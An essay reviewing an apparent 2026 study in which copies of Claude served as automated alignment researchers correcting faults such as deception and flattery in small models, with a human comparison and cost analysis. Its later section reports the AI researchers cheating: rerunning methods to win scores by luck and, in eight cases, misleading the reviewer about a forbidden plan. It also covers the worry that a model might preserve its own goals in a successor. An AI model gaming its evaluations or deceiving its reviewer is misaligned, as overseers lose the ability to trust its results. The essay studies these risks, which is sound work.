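AI systems that do research don't have to grow up first, as humans do. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten faults in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The faults included deception, flattering the user, seeking power and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

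For each fault, four copies of Claude first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

- It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
- Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by training on test questions or imitating a stronger model.
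- The researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
- A separate program scored it on three to five tests, disqualified it if its general abilities had fallen, and posted the result for the other copies to read.

A method's score was how far it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also helped on larger models and on a test the AI researchers never saw.

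For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

That comparison makes the difference look larger than it was. The 20 per cent is the average of six people's ideas, while the 85 per cent comes from the best of more than 150 attempts. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. If the two groups' ideas had been equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would have beaten the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations, for the same reason that a couple does better when choosing from more embryos. The people also couldn't test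 and improve their ideas, which is why Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The AI researchers could run many cheap trials. Claude cost about $4 an hour, so five copies working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips they used for training. One person at $150 an hour cost $1,200 for eight hours. The AI researchers' ideas were mostly familiar. For flattery, 98 per cent of the methods used the same published technique. Starting Claude from a human idea made no difference, which suggests that trial and improvement mattered more than the choice of direction.

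This work is useful to a field short of researchers, and it supports using AI where tests are quick and reliable. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents also outperformed people on the more open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. But that problem, too, came with a score the agents could improve.

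Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Some faults are so new or rare that nobody has a test for them. Others might appear only after an agent has worked for days. Run one after another, 150 trials take 75 hours at 30 minutes each, but over a year at three days each. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where results come sooner. Automated researchers might therefore need extra time as much as human ones do.

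### Asking a model to remove its own faults

An AI that does safety research may also have the fault it is trying to remove. A model that subtly favours its own goals could produce a training method that preserves those goals in its successor, and the tests might not reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 methods and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, Claude had rerun the same method to get a better score by luck. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as results came from cheating. It is encouraging that the cheating was caught, but the reviewer was the same model as the researchers, so it may have missed the same things they did. Anthropic adds that Claude's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

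The same study also included a test closer to what companies may soon do, in which Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 had guided its work with the same automated audit that produced the final score. The models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a much smaller difference than the one between a person and a superintelligence.

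In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that people first use AI researchers for experiments with clear results. Some of these experiments would test ways to evaluate research that is harder to check, and ways to catch a model that is scheming, or hiding its real goals. People would rely on AI for the harder work only once those methods had improved. This is a good answer to the claim that people could never check an AI's proposals, because it treats checking as a skill that research can improve. For example, researchers can plant known errors in a proposal and count how many the reviewers find, which gives a measured value for the 5 per cent I assumed above, although they can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.
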